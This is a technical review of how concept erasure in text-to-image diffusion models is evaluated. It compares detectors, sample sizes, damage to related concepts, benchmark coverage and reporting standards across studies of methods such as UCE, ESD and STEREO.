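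The result also depends on which labels the classifier can assign. Lu and colleagues mention an ImageNet classifier in their main text, which would normally have 1,000 labels, but their appendix describes a classifier trained on Imagenette, which has ten. Imagenette doesn't include airliners, one of the ten objects in their study, so a ten-label classifier could never have identified one. It would also have to give every picture one of its ten labels, so some substitutes would probably get the target's label by accident. STEREO's score of 0.0% therefore makes the 1,000-label list more likely.

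The CLIP score doesn't depend on a fixed set of labels, but it can stay high when the object is no longer recognisable. In the shuffled-church test in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, a classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001, while the CLIP similarity to "church" fell by only 10%. Stone, windows and sky are apparently enough to keep the CLIP score high.

Wei and colleagues' comparison of three detectors with human labels covers four erased objects (bicycles, backpacks, cats and fire hydrants), with 50 images per object and erasure method. ML-Decoder is a classifier that can give a picture several labels, and ShareGPT4V is a vision-language model that writes a long caption, from which the researchers extracted objects. The overlap between the detector's labels $P$ and the human labels $T$ is $|P \cap T| / |P \cup T|$:

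| Detector | Unedited model | MACE | UCE | ESD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ML-Decoder | 0.970 | 0.681 | 0.653 | 0.698 |
| CLIP with a threshold | 0.965 | 0.488 | 0.515 | 0.519 |
| ShareGPT4V | 1.000 | 0.354 | 0.355 | 0.395 |

ShareGPT4V, the vision-language model, is perfect on the unedited model's images but the worst of the three on the edited models' images. It is old, and a current model may do much better on edited models' images, but a good result on unedited images wouldn't show that it does.

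The scores measure overlap across every object in the picture, so they don't show how often each detector gets the *target* wrong. If a cat sits on a chair beside a table and the caption mentions only the cat, the score is one third even though the detector found the target.

What a tester needs is the share $s$ of pictures containing the target in which the detector finds it, and the share $f$ of pictures without the target in which it reports one anyway. If the detector reports the target in a share $r$ of all the images, the true rate is

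$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a detector flags 6% of images as containing a church, and it correctly flags 90% of the images that do contain one. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the images without a church, the true rate is 5.6%. If it wrongly flags 5% of them, the true rate is only 1.2%. After a good erasure, most images don't contain the target, so false positives can make up most of the score. The tester should estimate both the detection rate and the false-positive rate on the edited model's own images, because the images it produces in place of churches, such as barns, are the most likely to confuse the detector.

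The unedited model's score also matters. When the prompt was the target's name, Wei and colleagues detected the art style in 67.8% of the unedited model's images and the brand logo in 42.7%. UCE reduced the logo figure to 6.4%, but 57.3% of the unedited model's images had already counted as successful erasures. The score alone can't show whether the model draws logos badly or the detector misses them.

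### Why ESD scores 1% in one study and 26.5% in another

It's tempting to blame the detectors for the gap between Lu and colleagues' low scores for ESD and Weng and colleagues' much higher one, but much else differs. The table also includes the CIFAR-10 test by Sun and colleagues:

| | Lu and colleagues | Weng and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts | Ten fairly specific objects, such as French horn and tench | Ten broad classes, such as bird and truck | The first five of the same broad classes |
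| Prompts | Standard prompts | Five, including "A painting of" the target and the bare name | One, "a photo of" the target |
| Detector | ResNet-50 classifier | GroundingDINO object detector | CLIP used as a classifier |
| What counts | The target is the top label | The target is anywhere in the picture | CLIP assigns the picture to the target class |
| Target found after ESD | 1.0% (ESD-u) or 3.6% (ESD-x) | 26.5% | 16.2% |

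The groups also trained their own edited models. The difference between the 1.0% here and the 12.6% in ESD-u's original paper suggests that this alone can change the results a great deal.

The last two columns can be compared more closely. On the first five CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer), Weng and colleagues' per-class figures average 28.9% for ESD and 20.0% for UCE. Sun and colleagues report 16.2% and 14.0%. The gap between the two studies remains when the concepts are matched, but the prompts, edited weights and detectors still differ. Running both detectors on the same images would isolate the detector's effect without requiring new edited models.

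### How many images it takes

If a model draws the target at a true rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that's still compatible with zero hits at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In one test by Weng and colleagues, a Receler model produced no cats in 150 images when they loaded embeddings learned on the unedited model. The true rate could still be about 2%. At that rate, someone who generates 100 images would have an 87% chance of getting at least one cat, and a service that generates a million images would produce about 20,000 with cats.

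Smaller samples leave the true rate much less certain. EraseEval uses five images per prompt, and zero hits in five are compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. A tester needs about 3,000 images without a hit to lower that limit to 0.1%.

These limits assume that the images are independent. If Weng and colleagues' five prompts share the same 30 random seeds, images made from the same seed may tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only 30 independent results, and the limit would rise to 9.5%. The limit also applies only to the prompts tested, so more images from "a photo of a church" would give no information about "a photo of a cathedral".

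The same calculation applies to baseline models that were never trained on the concept. One of the researchers behind *Opt-In Art* inspected 10,000 of the filtered photographs by hand and found 71 containing art, mostly sculptures, but no paintings. The full set of 9.11 million could still contain about 2,700 paintings.

### Keeping the best of several images

Some probes generate several images and count only the best one. If each image shows the target with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the selection always picks out a success, the recovery rate is

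$$R_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model generates the target in 1% of images, the chance that at least one of 24 images shows it is 21%. If the rate is 5%, the chance is 71%. Generating more images can therefore make the erasure look much less thorough, even though the rate per image hasn't changed.

The noise-based probe of Lu and colleagues keeps the best of 24 images by CLIP score. The table compares its results with what the formula gives for 24 ordinary images, using the rates from their usual test:

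| Method | Usual test, one image (%) | Best of 24 ordinary images, by the formula (%) | Noise-based probe (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 4.4 | 66 | 21.9 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 62 | 13.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 59 | 30.7 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 41 | 11.0 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 21 | 27.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 13 | 2.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 0 | 1.1 |

For five of the seven methods, the probe recovers less than repeated ordinary sampling could in principle. Its recovery exceeds the formula's value only for ESD-u and STEREO, and by only about one point for STEREO.

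However, the formula gives only an upper limit, because objects may return at different rates and CLIP may pick an image that the classifier then rejects. For example, UCE's 4.4% might come from one object that returns 44% of the time and nine that never do. Then 24 tries would recover the first object almost every time and the others never, for an average of about 10%, and the probe's 21.9% would be a real gain. The missing control is to generate 24 ordinary images per prompt, select one with CLIP in the same way, and classify it. Without that control, a higher rate than in the usual test isn't evidence that the added noise had any effect. The classifier-guided probe also searches 24 settings, so it needs the same control.

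### What averages hide

ESD's 26.5% in Weng and colleagues' benchmark is an average over ten classes whose results vary widely. After erasure, prompts for automobiles still produced them in 59.3% of images, and prompts for birds did so in 10.0%. Each figure comes from 150 images, so the 95% intervals are roughly 51% to 67% and 6% to 16%, and chance can't explain the gap.

Automobiles were also the hardest class for UCE and Receler, at 44.0% and 50.7%. Weng and colleagues suggest that the concept is harder to suppress because automobiles vary so much in appearance. The detector, GroundingDINO, might also contribute, since it counts cars in the background of street scenes, where they are common. Running it on the edited model's pictures of ordinary streets would show how often it detects a car when the prompt didn't mention one.

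When rates vary this much between concepts, the choice of concepts affects the average more than the number of images does. ESD's ten class rates have a standard deviation of about 13 points. If the classes were a random sample of everyday objects, the average for such objects could plausibly lie between 17% and 36%, and generating more images of the same ten would hardly narrow that range. The small standard deviations that Lu and colleagues report for their accuracies measure variation across runs, so they are evidence that the result is repeatable for those objects, but not that it would hold for others.

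The best method on average can also be the wrong choice for a particular concept. UCE has a lower average than ESD, but it lets more airplanes through (36.0% compared with 27.3%). Receler has the lowest average of the three but the highest rate for frogs (25.3%, compared with 19.3% for ESD and 14.7% for UCE).

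## Damage to other concepts that control sets miss

Averages over control concepts can hide just as much, because most control sets contain things that have little to do with the target. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li and colleagues erased guns with six methods and computed CLIP scores on 10,000 COCO captions. Co-Erasing, which learns from reference pictures as well as prompts, and TICoE, the paper's own method, both scored 0.304. The researchers also measured how well each model could still draw a camera, which has a similar shape to a gun and which people also hold up and point. The unedited model scored 92.5%, TICoE 92.1% and Co-Erasing 39.7%. Few COCO captions mention anything similar to a gun, so the CLIP average barely reflected the loss of cameras.

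### Why the harm falls close to the target

UCE can damage related concepts because it shifts each embedding $d$ in proportion to $s(d)$, its overlap with the target. If the target is "cat", the developer wants $s$ to be close to 1 for "kitten" and close to 0 for "tiger". But the text encoder probably places both words near "cat", so an edit that affects one tends to affect the other. For "bicycle", $s$ is close to 0, so a control set of bicycles would make the edit look precise even if it damaged images of tigers.

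Methods that train the model have no such formula, but they change weights that the target shares with its neighbours. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then prompted for five other artists (Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Munch and Warhol) and five objects (apple, cup, sofa, bicycle and dog), with 100 prompts for each. The table shows how often detectors failed to find the prompted artist or object. ConceptPrune deletes weights linked to the target, and CeFlune is the paper's own method.

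| Method | Van Gogh missing (%) | Other artists missing (%) | Objects missing (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| UCE | 43.5 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5 | 39.2 | 0.9 |
| ESD | 90.0 | 37.0 | 0.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 92.0 | 27.2 | 0.7 |
| CeFlune | 100.0 | 22.8 | 3.0 |

After ESD, the generator leaves out the objects no more often than before, but it fails to reproduce the other artists' styles six times as often. A tester who used only apples and dogs as controls would have reported no damage.

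### Four kinds of neighbour

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, ICCV 2025) introduced EraseBench, a benchmark built from such neighbours. It has over 100 concepts, with more than ten prompts per concept and ten images per prompt. Language models proposed many of the concepts, and people then removed the ones that image generators couldn't draw reliably.

The benchmark covers four kinds of relation. The first is look-alikes, such as tigers and lynxes for "cat". The second is similar artists, such as Cézanne and Bernard for Van Gogh. The third, which the paper calls "subset-superset", is mostly close relatives, such as guppies for "goldfish". The fourth is things that people often mention together, such as lock and key or needle and thread.

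CLIP then classifies the pictures. The table gives accuracy on three kinds of neighbour after erasure, and the last column shows how often the erased object itself still appeared in the look-alike test:

| Method | Look-alikes (%) | Similar artists (%) | Companions (%) | Erased object (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 | 86.5 |
| UCE | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 | 41.8 |
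| ESD | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 | 24.5 |
| MACE | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 | 15.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 | 8.7 |
| Receler | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 | 8.1 |

For close relatives, accuracy fell from 92.1% in the unedited model to 66.9% with MACE, 60.1% with AdvUnlearn and 36.7% with Receler. Receler's result is the most disappointing because the method includes a penalty for affecting other concepts. Companion concepts are a useful addition because a key doesn't look much like a lock, so visual resemblance can't explain the damage to them. The likelier cause is that captions tend to mention the two together.

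UCE keeps nearly all its accuracy on look-alikes, but it also leaves the erased object in 41.8% of images, so some of its precision comes from weak erasure. Amara and colleagues score methods by the harmonic mean of erasure of the name, erasure of paraphrases and accuracy on neighbours. The top method depends on how the neighbours are related to the erased concept. Receler scores highest on look-alikes, MACE on artists and close relatives, and UCE on companions.

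Accuracy also misses damage that leaves the object recognisable. Amara and colleagues scored images with a model, trained on human feedback, that gives higher scores to images with fewer visible flaws. After UCE erased "cat", the score for related concepts fell from 87.7 to 72.4, slightly below the scores for MACE and AdvUnlearn. UCE did better than those two when the erased concept was "goat", "lock" or "goldfish", but it still lost 6 to 10 points. In a small study, 11 people compared pairs of images from the unedited model and the UCE model. They preferred the unedited model's images for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them, though the two models were closer on how well the image matched its label.

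### Near and far controls in the same test

EraseBench has no distant controls for comparison. Wei and colleagues included both kinds in EMMA, with up to 15 random concepts from the target's own domain and the five that ChatGPT considered most similar to the target. Accuracy on these controls was:

| Method | Random objects (%) | Similar objects (%) | Random styles (%) | Similar styles (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
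| Unedited model | 94.4 | 94.5 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| UCE | 93.4 | 86.0 | 39.7 | 30.2 |
| MACE | 91.6 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 58.1 |
| ESD | 87.8 | 74.6 | 31.3 | 20.0 |

For objects, UCE loses 1 point on random controls and 8.5 on controls similar to the erased concept. For styles, the losses are large even on random controls, presumably because all art styles are fairly similar to one another.

General quality scores can improve even when erasure damages other concepts. ESD lost 20 points on similar objects, but its FID against COCO photographs improved from 42.85 to 34.81. Wei and colleagues computed FID on images from the erasure and control prompts, so replacing the target with something more like an ordinary photograph could improve the score.

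Some of EMMA's control figures are hard to attribute to erasure. After MACE erased one celebrity, accuracy on randomly chosen other celebrities rose from 78.7% to 89.9%. There is no obvious reason why the edit would improve those likenesses, so the runs may have differed in some other way, and gaps of a few points deserve caution.

Saha and colleagues counted everything outside the target's branch of their concept tree as a control. CLIP accuracy on these controls fell from 92.2% to 66.9% for UCE, the best of their six methods, and to 53.3% for SPM, the worst. The loss was greater for concepts closer to the target, whether the researchers measured distance by text embedding or by the number of differing attributes. In one example, erasing "blue couch" with any of the methods left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

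### Colours and materials that attach to the wrong object

Control prompts usually name one object, so they can't show whether an edit disturbs the way the model combines several objects. Saha and colleagues tested this with prompts that gave the target an attribute and added a control, such as a wooden bench (the target) and a bird (the control). They checked whether the attribute had spread to the control, which in this example would produce a wooden bird.

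CLIP already found the equivalent of a wooden bird in 35.0% of the unedited model's images. Erasure raised the rate to between 52.1% (UCE) and 61.1% (SPM). Attention maps showed the word "wooden" acting on the bird once the bench was erased.

The wooden birds are a real side effect for the user, but they may not mean that the edit damaged the model's knowledge of birds. The prompt still contains "wooden", and the bench that word should describe is missing. A model that never trained on benches might well produce wooden birds too.

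### Changes in how the model draws people

Erasing an object can also change what the model draws for "a person". Wei and colleagues generated images from neutral prompts and from versions that specified a gender or ethnicity, then compared them:

$$B_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\text{sim}(I_n^{(i)}, I_{\text{ref}}^{(i)}) - \text{sim}(I_n^{(i)}, I_a^{(i)})\right]$$

Here $I_n$ is a neutral image, $I_{\text{ref}}$ is an image from the reference group, and $I_a$ is an image from the comparison group. The reference group is men for gender and White people for ethnicity. A positive score means the neutral images look more like the reference group.

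With CLIP as the similarity measure, the unedited model's gender score was 0.005. ESD raised it in all five domains, to between 0.007 and 0.014, while the other methods gave mixed results. Wei and colleagues write that ESD also consistently amplified ethnic bias, but their CLIP scores don't support this. The score for Black people fell from 0.031 to between 0.024 and 0.028, and the score for Asian people stayed at 0.021 or fell.

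The changes are tiny, and the results table gives no margins of error. A lower score may also be a sign of damage, because if a model responds less to words such as "woman" and "man", the two sets of images will look more alike and the score will move towards zero. FMN reduced gender and ethnicity scores in every domain, but it also lowered accuracy on random objects from 92.9% to 75.0%.

### Thoroughness has a price

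In Lu and colleagues' comparison, the two methods that were best at resisting most of the probes, STEREO and gradient ascent, also had the lowest control accuracy (52.8% and 52.2%, versus 75.0% for UCE). Across all seven methods, learned embeddings tended to recover the target more often when control accuracy was higher (rank correlation 0.93).

The size of this trade-off varies by method, though. Learned embeddings recovered the target less than half as often from ESD-u as from ESD-x, and ESD-u's control accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. Task vectors resisted learned embeddings as well as STEREO did, and their control accuracy was 7.6 points higher. Most controls in that study were distant from the target concept, such as golf balls for "church", so every method probably damaged closely related concepts more than it damaged the controls.

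Protecting the neighbours explicitly is an obvious remedy, but it can weaken the erasure. For UCE with a single target $c$, let $K$ be the part of the inverted matrix that comes from the preserved concepts. If $K$ has an inverse, the target's own shift is

$$s(c) = \frac{q}{1+q}, \qquad q = c^T K^{-1} c$$

Adding another concept $d$ to the preserve list lowers $q$ by

$$\frac{(c^T K^{-1} d)^2}{1 + d^T K^{-1} d}$$

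The more $d$ overlaps with the target, the larger the reduction can be. Protecting tigers, lynxes and panthers therefore reduces how far "cat" itself moves towards the guide.

Amara and colleagues saw the same pattern in example images. When they erased cats and told the method to preserve houses, elephants and boats, images of animals that resemble cats did not improve. Adding those animals to the preservation list one by one improved their images, though not to the original quality, and the model gradually began to generate cats again.

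Another of their experiments suggests that the trade-off isn't rigid. When they erased a target together with its paraphrases, visually similar concepts had an average flaw score of 78.3% (higher means fewer flaws), compared with 71.9% when they erased the target alone and 71.4% when they erased it alongside unrelated concepts. Covering the concept more fully apparently did less harm to similar concepts, the opposite of what one would expect.

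### A model that draws nothing

SAeUron looks for features in the model's internal activity that go with the target and suppresses them. In the CeFlune study, Li and colleagues report that it removed all six targets from 100% of images, but its mean CLIP score on 200 COCO captions fell from 25.75 to 14.07. With Van Gogh erased, the detector also failed to find the apple, cup, sofa, bicycle or dog in any image that should have shown one.

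A generator that returned grey static for every input would pass almost every probe, because the probes count pictures of the target. It would score zero on names, descriptions, learned embeddings, inverted latents and every sampler setting. It might fail only the masked-centre test when that test is scored on the whole picture, because the pixels the tester supplied still show most of a church.

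Models treated with gradient ascent or STEREO still draw about half of the control concepts on request, so general damage alone wouldn't explain why they draw the target in less than 1% of images. By contrast, we can't learn anything about the target from SAeUron's perfect erasure score in this test.

This may be unfair to SAeUron. The researchers were testing a competitor's method, and its CLIP score fell to between 12.8 and 14.5 for every target, which could point to a problem with the setup. ConceptPrune's score also fell, from 25.56 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a mean of 15.16 after they adapted it to Stable Diffusion 3.

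The same study includes an example of the opposite failure, in which the edit preserved nearly everything, including the concepts it was supposed to erase. On Stable Diffusion 3, UCE's mean CLIP score was 25.36, compared with 25.37 for the unedited model, but the targets were missing from only 35.1% of its images, up from 31.4% before the edit.

SAeUron's collapse also casts doubt on the artist detector, which counts a style as present if it is among the classifier's top ten guesses. The model couldn't draw a dog, yet the detector found the requested style in 45.4% of its images for Monet, Munch and three other artists. Those images had a CLIP score of only 14.02. The detector probably finds styles that aren't there, so the other methods may have damaged neighbouring artists more than their scores suggest.

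### Whether newer methods do better

TICoE tries to learn the boundary of a concept more exactly. It mixes the embeddings of many descriptions of the target, such as "gothic church" and "church tower", and trains on reference pictures at several scales so that the model can separate the target's features from incidental ones. After erasing tench, Li and colleagues measured how well three other sea and freshwater animals survived:

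| Method | Dolphin (%) | Whale (%) | Goldfish (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 100.0 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| ESD | 94.5 | 75.6 | 75.9 |
| SPM | 89.1 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| FMN | 92.7 | 91.1 | 70.4 |
| UCE | 90.9 | 75.6 | 59.6 |
| Co-Erasing | 87.3 | 60.0 | 48.2 |
| TICoE | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.3 |

Goldfish, the only other fish, usually show the largest loss, and TICoE almost eliminates it. Each percentage appears to be out of roughly 50 images, which is enough to distinguish TICoE from UCE on goldfish but not from FMN on whales. The same researchers designed the method, the preservation score and the list of related concepts. They tested robustness only with text prompts, so it is an open question whether TICoE would withstand learned embeddings or inverted latents.

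CeFlune limits damage by editing fewer parts of the model. It compares each linear layer's activity under the target's name and under an empty prompt, and changes only the layers that respond differently. To erase parachutes, it changed 6 of 264 layers. Its training objective resembles ESD's, with an extra term that discourages changes to the prediction in directions unrelated to the target. But every term concerns the model's response to the target's name, so none directly protects its response to other names, such as "Munch".

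On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CeFlune removed the targets from 96.8% of images and had a mean CLIP score of 24.57. STEREO's figures were 96.3% and 24.74, so CeFlune is hardly an improvement on these measures. CeFlune's mean also obscures one bad result, a CLIP score of 19.58 when the target was a parachute. The other five targets averaged 25.57, close to the unedited model's score.

The results for neighbouring artists are mixed too. CeFlune lost fewer of them than ESD or AdvUnlearn, as measured by the artist detector, but its CLIP score for those prompts fell from 31.54 to 24.93, compared with 29.05 for ESD and 29.93 for AdvUnlearn. The researchers describe related and unrelated concepts as largely intact, which seems to overstate the result.

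CPE, a method developed by a different group, had the most encouraging results in the comparison. It adds small gates meant to act only on the target. It removed church, garbage truck, parachute and tench from at least 99.5% of images and left the CLIP score on COCO captions unchanged. But it removed Van Gogh from only 13.0%, so the gates don't suit every kind of concept. COCO captions are also only distantly related to the erased concepts, so there could be undetected damage to closer ones, such as cathedrals or goldfish.

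### Where Van Gogh ends and Munch begins

All these figures depend on what counts as part of the target. EraseBench treats pandas as a neighbour that should survive the erasure of bears, although a giant panda is a bear. It also lists sundaes among the concepts that should survive the erasure of ice cream. Some of what the benchmark counts as damage is therefore arguably correct erasure.

SEE's concept tree gives a clear rule for objects with attributes. For example, erasing "red car" should not affect blue cars. Art styles have no such tree, so Lu and colleagues' question about Van Gogh and Munch has no obvious answer.

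In EraseBench's Van Gogh example, a successful edit has to stop the model from following a description of Post-Impressionist painting with swirling brushstrokes and vibrant, unblended colours, without changing how it imitates Émile Bernard, another Post-Impressionist. If the two painters share some of that technique, this is difficult, because the model must still produce the technique when a prompt names Bernard but not when a prompt describes it. Guidance-based avoidance can do this because it works through the wording of the prompt. It would be harder with destruction-based removal, which has to weaken the model's ability to produce the shared technique.

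A strict standard of erasure might make some loss of Munch's style unavoidable, but a loss of Warhol's would be much harder to justify. The CeFlune study averages Munch and Warhol into one score for related artists, so readers can't tell which of the two its edits affected.

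## What an evaluation should include

The tests an evaluation needs depend on what the developer claims. "This model no longer draws churches" can mean at least four things:

| Claim | What to test | Tester's access | Controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent on request | Prompts that name the target, alone and with added words | Ordinary use | The unedited model on the same prompts; near and distant control concepts |
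| Robust to users | Also synonyms, descriptions, and any other input or setting that users can change | The same as a user's, plus public models as surrogates | Also a score for whatever part of the target the tester supplied |
| Safe to release as weights | Also embeddings and latents found with the edited model, other samplers, classifier steering and fine-tuning | White-box | Also the same searches for a concept nobody erased and for one the model never learned |
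| Equivalent to never trained | Also what the model draws in place of the target, and how fast it relearns the target | White-box, plus a reference model trained without the target | The reference model, on every test |

Each row adds tests to the one before it. The pass mark also changes for the last claim, where the edited model should draw the target about as often as the reference model does, even if that rate isn't zero.

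For released weights, the choice of fine-tuning pictures also matters. In *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026), the researchers erased an abstract art style, then fine-tuned the models either on pictures in one other style or on a random selection of everything else. The style clearly came back in the models erased with SalUn and SDD, especially after fine-tuning on the random selection. Fine-tuning on one narrow subject could therefore make an erasure look more durable than it is.

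### When silence on request is enough

A company that keeps its weights private might object that its model only needs to avoid producing the concept when prompted for it. Its customers can't search for embeddings or fine-tune the model, so the company could argue that those methods pose no risk and don't need testing.

Prompts that name the target are a sufficient test if the service accepts only typed text, fixes its own sampler settings, and promises only that the model won't draw the target when a customer names it. A greetings-card website might make this promise about a rival's mascot. But it hardly needs concept erasure, since a prompt filter would do the same job and customers couldn't switch it off. If the website promises that customers won't get the mascot at all, it also has to test prompts that describe the mascot without naming it, even though its customers can only type.

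The objection doesn't hold for image editing, because many editing tools turn the customer's photograph into noise and generate a new version from it, as Weng and colleagues point out. In their tests, noise recovered with the unedited model brought the target back in about 95% of UCE's images when the prompt was empty. Reproducing a church that was already in the customer's photograph may do no harm, but it's more serious if the target is a real person's face and the tool will rework any photograph of that person.

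A personalisation service that lets customers upload pictures of their dog may well learn the new embedding on its own edited model. The search for that embedding then runs with white-box access, even though the customer never sees the weights. For UCE, the relevant rate would be the 90.4% that Weng and colleagues measured with white-box embeddings, and the black-box rate of 35.7% would badly understate the risk.

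If the closed service's weights leaked, outsiders could probe the model as they could an open release. Image tests can't measure how likely a leak is, but the developer has the weights and can run the white-box probes before launch. The results would show how much the erasure depends on keeping the weights secret.

### Which benchmarks test what

No published benchmark covers all the routes by which a concept can return. In the table, "partly" means the benchmark uses prompts found by automated search but no ordinary synonyms or descriptions.

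| Benchmark | Wording | Embeddings | Images | Sampling | Fine-tuning | Neighbouring concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEE | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| EMMA | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| EraseBench | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| EraseEval | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| M-ErasureBench | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues' probes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly distant ones |

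Fine-tuning is tested only in separate studies. The benchmarks that measure damage to concepts close to the erased one use only text, while those that use embeddings and images don't measure that damage. Readers who want both have to combine results from models edited by different groups, whose versions of the same method can behave very differently.

Evaluations also rarely combine probes, although classifier steering and added noise together recovered the erased concept after UCE far more often than either did alone.

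Shared software might make it easier to run all the tests on the same weights. MCML's *From Concepts to Certificates* (2026), the announcement of a November 2026 lecture, mentions eval-unlearn, an open-source library for comparing unlearning methods, but doesn't list the library's tests.

### A report card for UCE and STEREO

Lu and colleagues' results are the best material for a worked example, because the same group ran all the tests on the same targets. The figures are classification accuracies:

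| Test | UCE (%) | STEREO (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard prompt | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Automated prompt search | 26.8 | 3.7 |
| Learned embedding | 71.2 | 6.3 |
| Added noise | 21.9 | 1.1 |
| Classifier steering | 45.6 | 5.8 |
| Classifier steering and noise | 75.6 | 20.3 |
| Completion after 5 steps | 42.7 | 3.2 |
| Completion after 10 steps | 62.1 | 21.2 |
| Average of the eight tests | 43.8 | 7.7 |
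| Worst of the eight tests | 75.6 | 21.2 |
| Control concepts, standard prompt | 75.0 | 52.8 |

The average depends on which tests are included. If the tester added eight more prompts that named the target, and each gave the same result as the first, UCE's average would fall from 43.8% to 24.1% and STEREO's from 7.7% to 3.9%, even though the models hadn't changed. The worst result would stay the same, and it's closer to what matters, since someone who wants a church can use whichever route works.

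Li and colleagues, in their paper on CeFlune, define resistance this way, as the highest recovery rate over a set of tests $\mathcal{A}$:

$$R = \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{A}} A_\pi$$

But $A_\pi$ averages over the erased concepts, so a single concept that always comes back can still go unnoticed. The paper's introduction also uses the average over tests to compare CeFlune with other methods.

The worst result can only rise as testers add probes, so a method that has had little testing will look good. The tester should fix the list of probes in advance and leave out tests that can't be interpreted. Inpainting, for example, would give STEREO a worst result of 63.8%, but the tester supplied most of each classified picture.

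The full profile is more useful than either number. UCE keeps most other concepts intact, and fine-tuning on unrelated pictures barely affects it, but the target can still be recovered through embeddings, latents and the sampler. That might be acceptable for a text-only service. STEREO resists text much better, but in its worst result it still draws the target at about 40% of the rate for concepts that were never erased, and Xiang and colleagues recovered churches from it for 78% of their pictures. Neither model's weights are safe to release if the concept must be gone.

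The card also has blanks for STEREO, because Suriyakumar and colleagues' fine-tuning study and EMMA's tests of similar concepts both included UCE but not STEREO. The blanks should stay visible, since dropping those rows would make STEREO look better tested than it is.

### What to report

In *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, Zhu (2026) found churches in 85.9% of the images from a UCE model edited to erase them. Lu and colleagues reported an average of 4.4% for UCE across ten objects. Zhu counted an image if "church" was among the classifier's top five labels, which explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. A reader would need the prompts, the guide concept and preferably the edited weights to explain the rest.

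A usable entry for one concept might look like this, with invented numbers:

> The model is Stable Diffusion 1.4, edited with UCE using an empty guide concept, and its weights are published. It generated one image per seed for seeds 1 to 1,500 from one standard prompt, with no search or selection. Sampling used DDIM with 50 steps, a guidance scale of 7.5 and no added noise. A ResNet-50 with 1,000 labels, counting only the top label, classified 66 images as churches, or 4.4% (95% interval 3.4% to 5.6%). For the unedited model with the same prompt and seeds, it classified 1,140 images as churches, or 76.0%. A hand check of the edited model's images found a church in 60 of the 66 flagged images and in 1 of 300 others.

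Readers can use the hand check to correct the rate. If 1 in 300 of the unflagged pictures contains a church, the detector missed about five, so the true count is near 65 and the corrected rate is 4.3%.

Most papers report less than this. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) does give its full sampler settings (Euler, 28 steps, guidance scale 3.5, 512-pixel images). Lu and colleagues' preprint describes "100 prompts spanning 13 concepts" and should have said whether that means 100 for each concept or about eight. The 0.6% for gradient ascent suggests 100 for each, because with eight there would be only about 77 object images, and a single hit would already be 1.3%.

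Testing with more seeds reduces the margin of error in the measured rate. For the unedited Flux model, *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports nudity in 75 of 200 images with one seed and 1,554 of 4,000 with 20 seeds. The rates are close, at 37.5% and 38.9%, but the margin of error falls from about 7 percentage points to 1.5 at best.

Zhu used 1,500 images per model and reported exact Clopper–Pearson intervals. For $k$ hits in $n$ images, a 95% interval runs from the 2.5% point of a Beta$(k, n-k+1)$ distribution to the 97.5% point of a Beta$(k+1, n-k)$ distribution. This interval still works with few or no hits, unlike the usual plus-or-minus formula.

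These intervals cover only sampling error. Zhu also scored the nudity tests with other detectors, and the methods ranked in the same order each time. But one detector flagged 29% to 99% of images where another flagged 0.8% to 18%. The ranking is therefore much better supported than any of the rates.

The prompts also made a large difference. With Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers sampling without changing the model's weights, Zhu found nudity in 14.1% of images from a standard set of indirect prompts and 85.5% of those from explicit prompts.

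An evaluation that searches for prompts to recover the erased concept should also report how many queries it used, because a failed search means very little without that number. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) ran automated prompt searches against models with sexual content erased. With 100 queries, the searches recovered nothing from the model erased with UCE. With 10,000, they succeeded 65% of the time, and the rate was still rising.

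### Whether the results carry over to Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calls the most widely used model in earlier erasure studies. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, by contrast, process the text and image together in a transformer, so they have no separate cross-attention layers to edit. They also use a second kind of text encoder, T5, alongside CLIP, as *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) notes. They are trained to predict a velocity, the direction in which to move the latent, whereas older models predict noise.

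Many older erasure methods don't run on newer image generators, such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, without changes. Li and colleagues list 23 methods and check, for each one, which models the original paper tested or the official code supports. Twenty methods meet either condition for the first generation of Stable Diffusion, six for Flux and two for Stable Diffusion 3.

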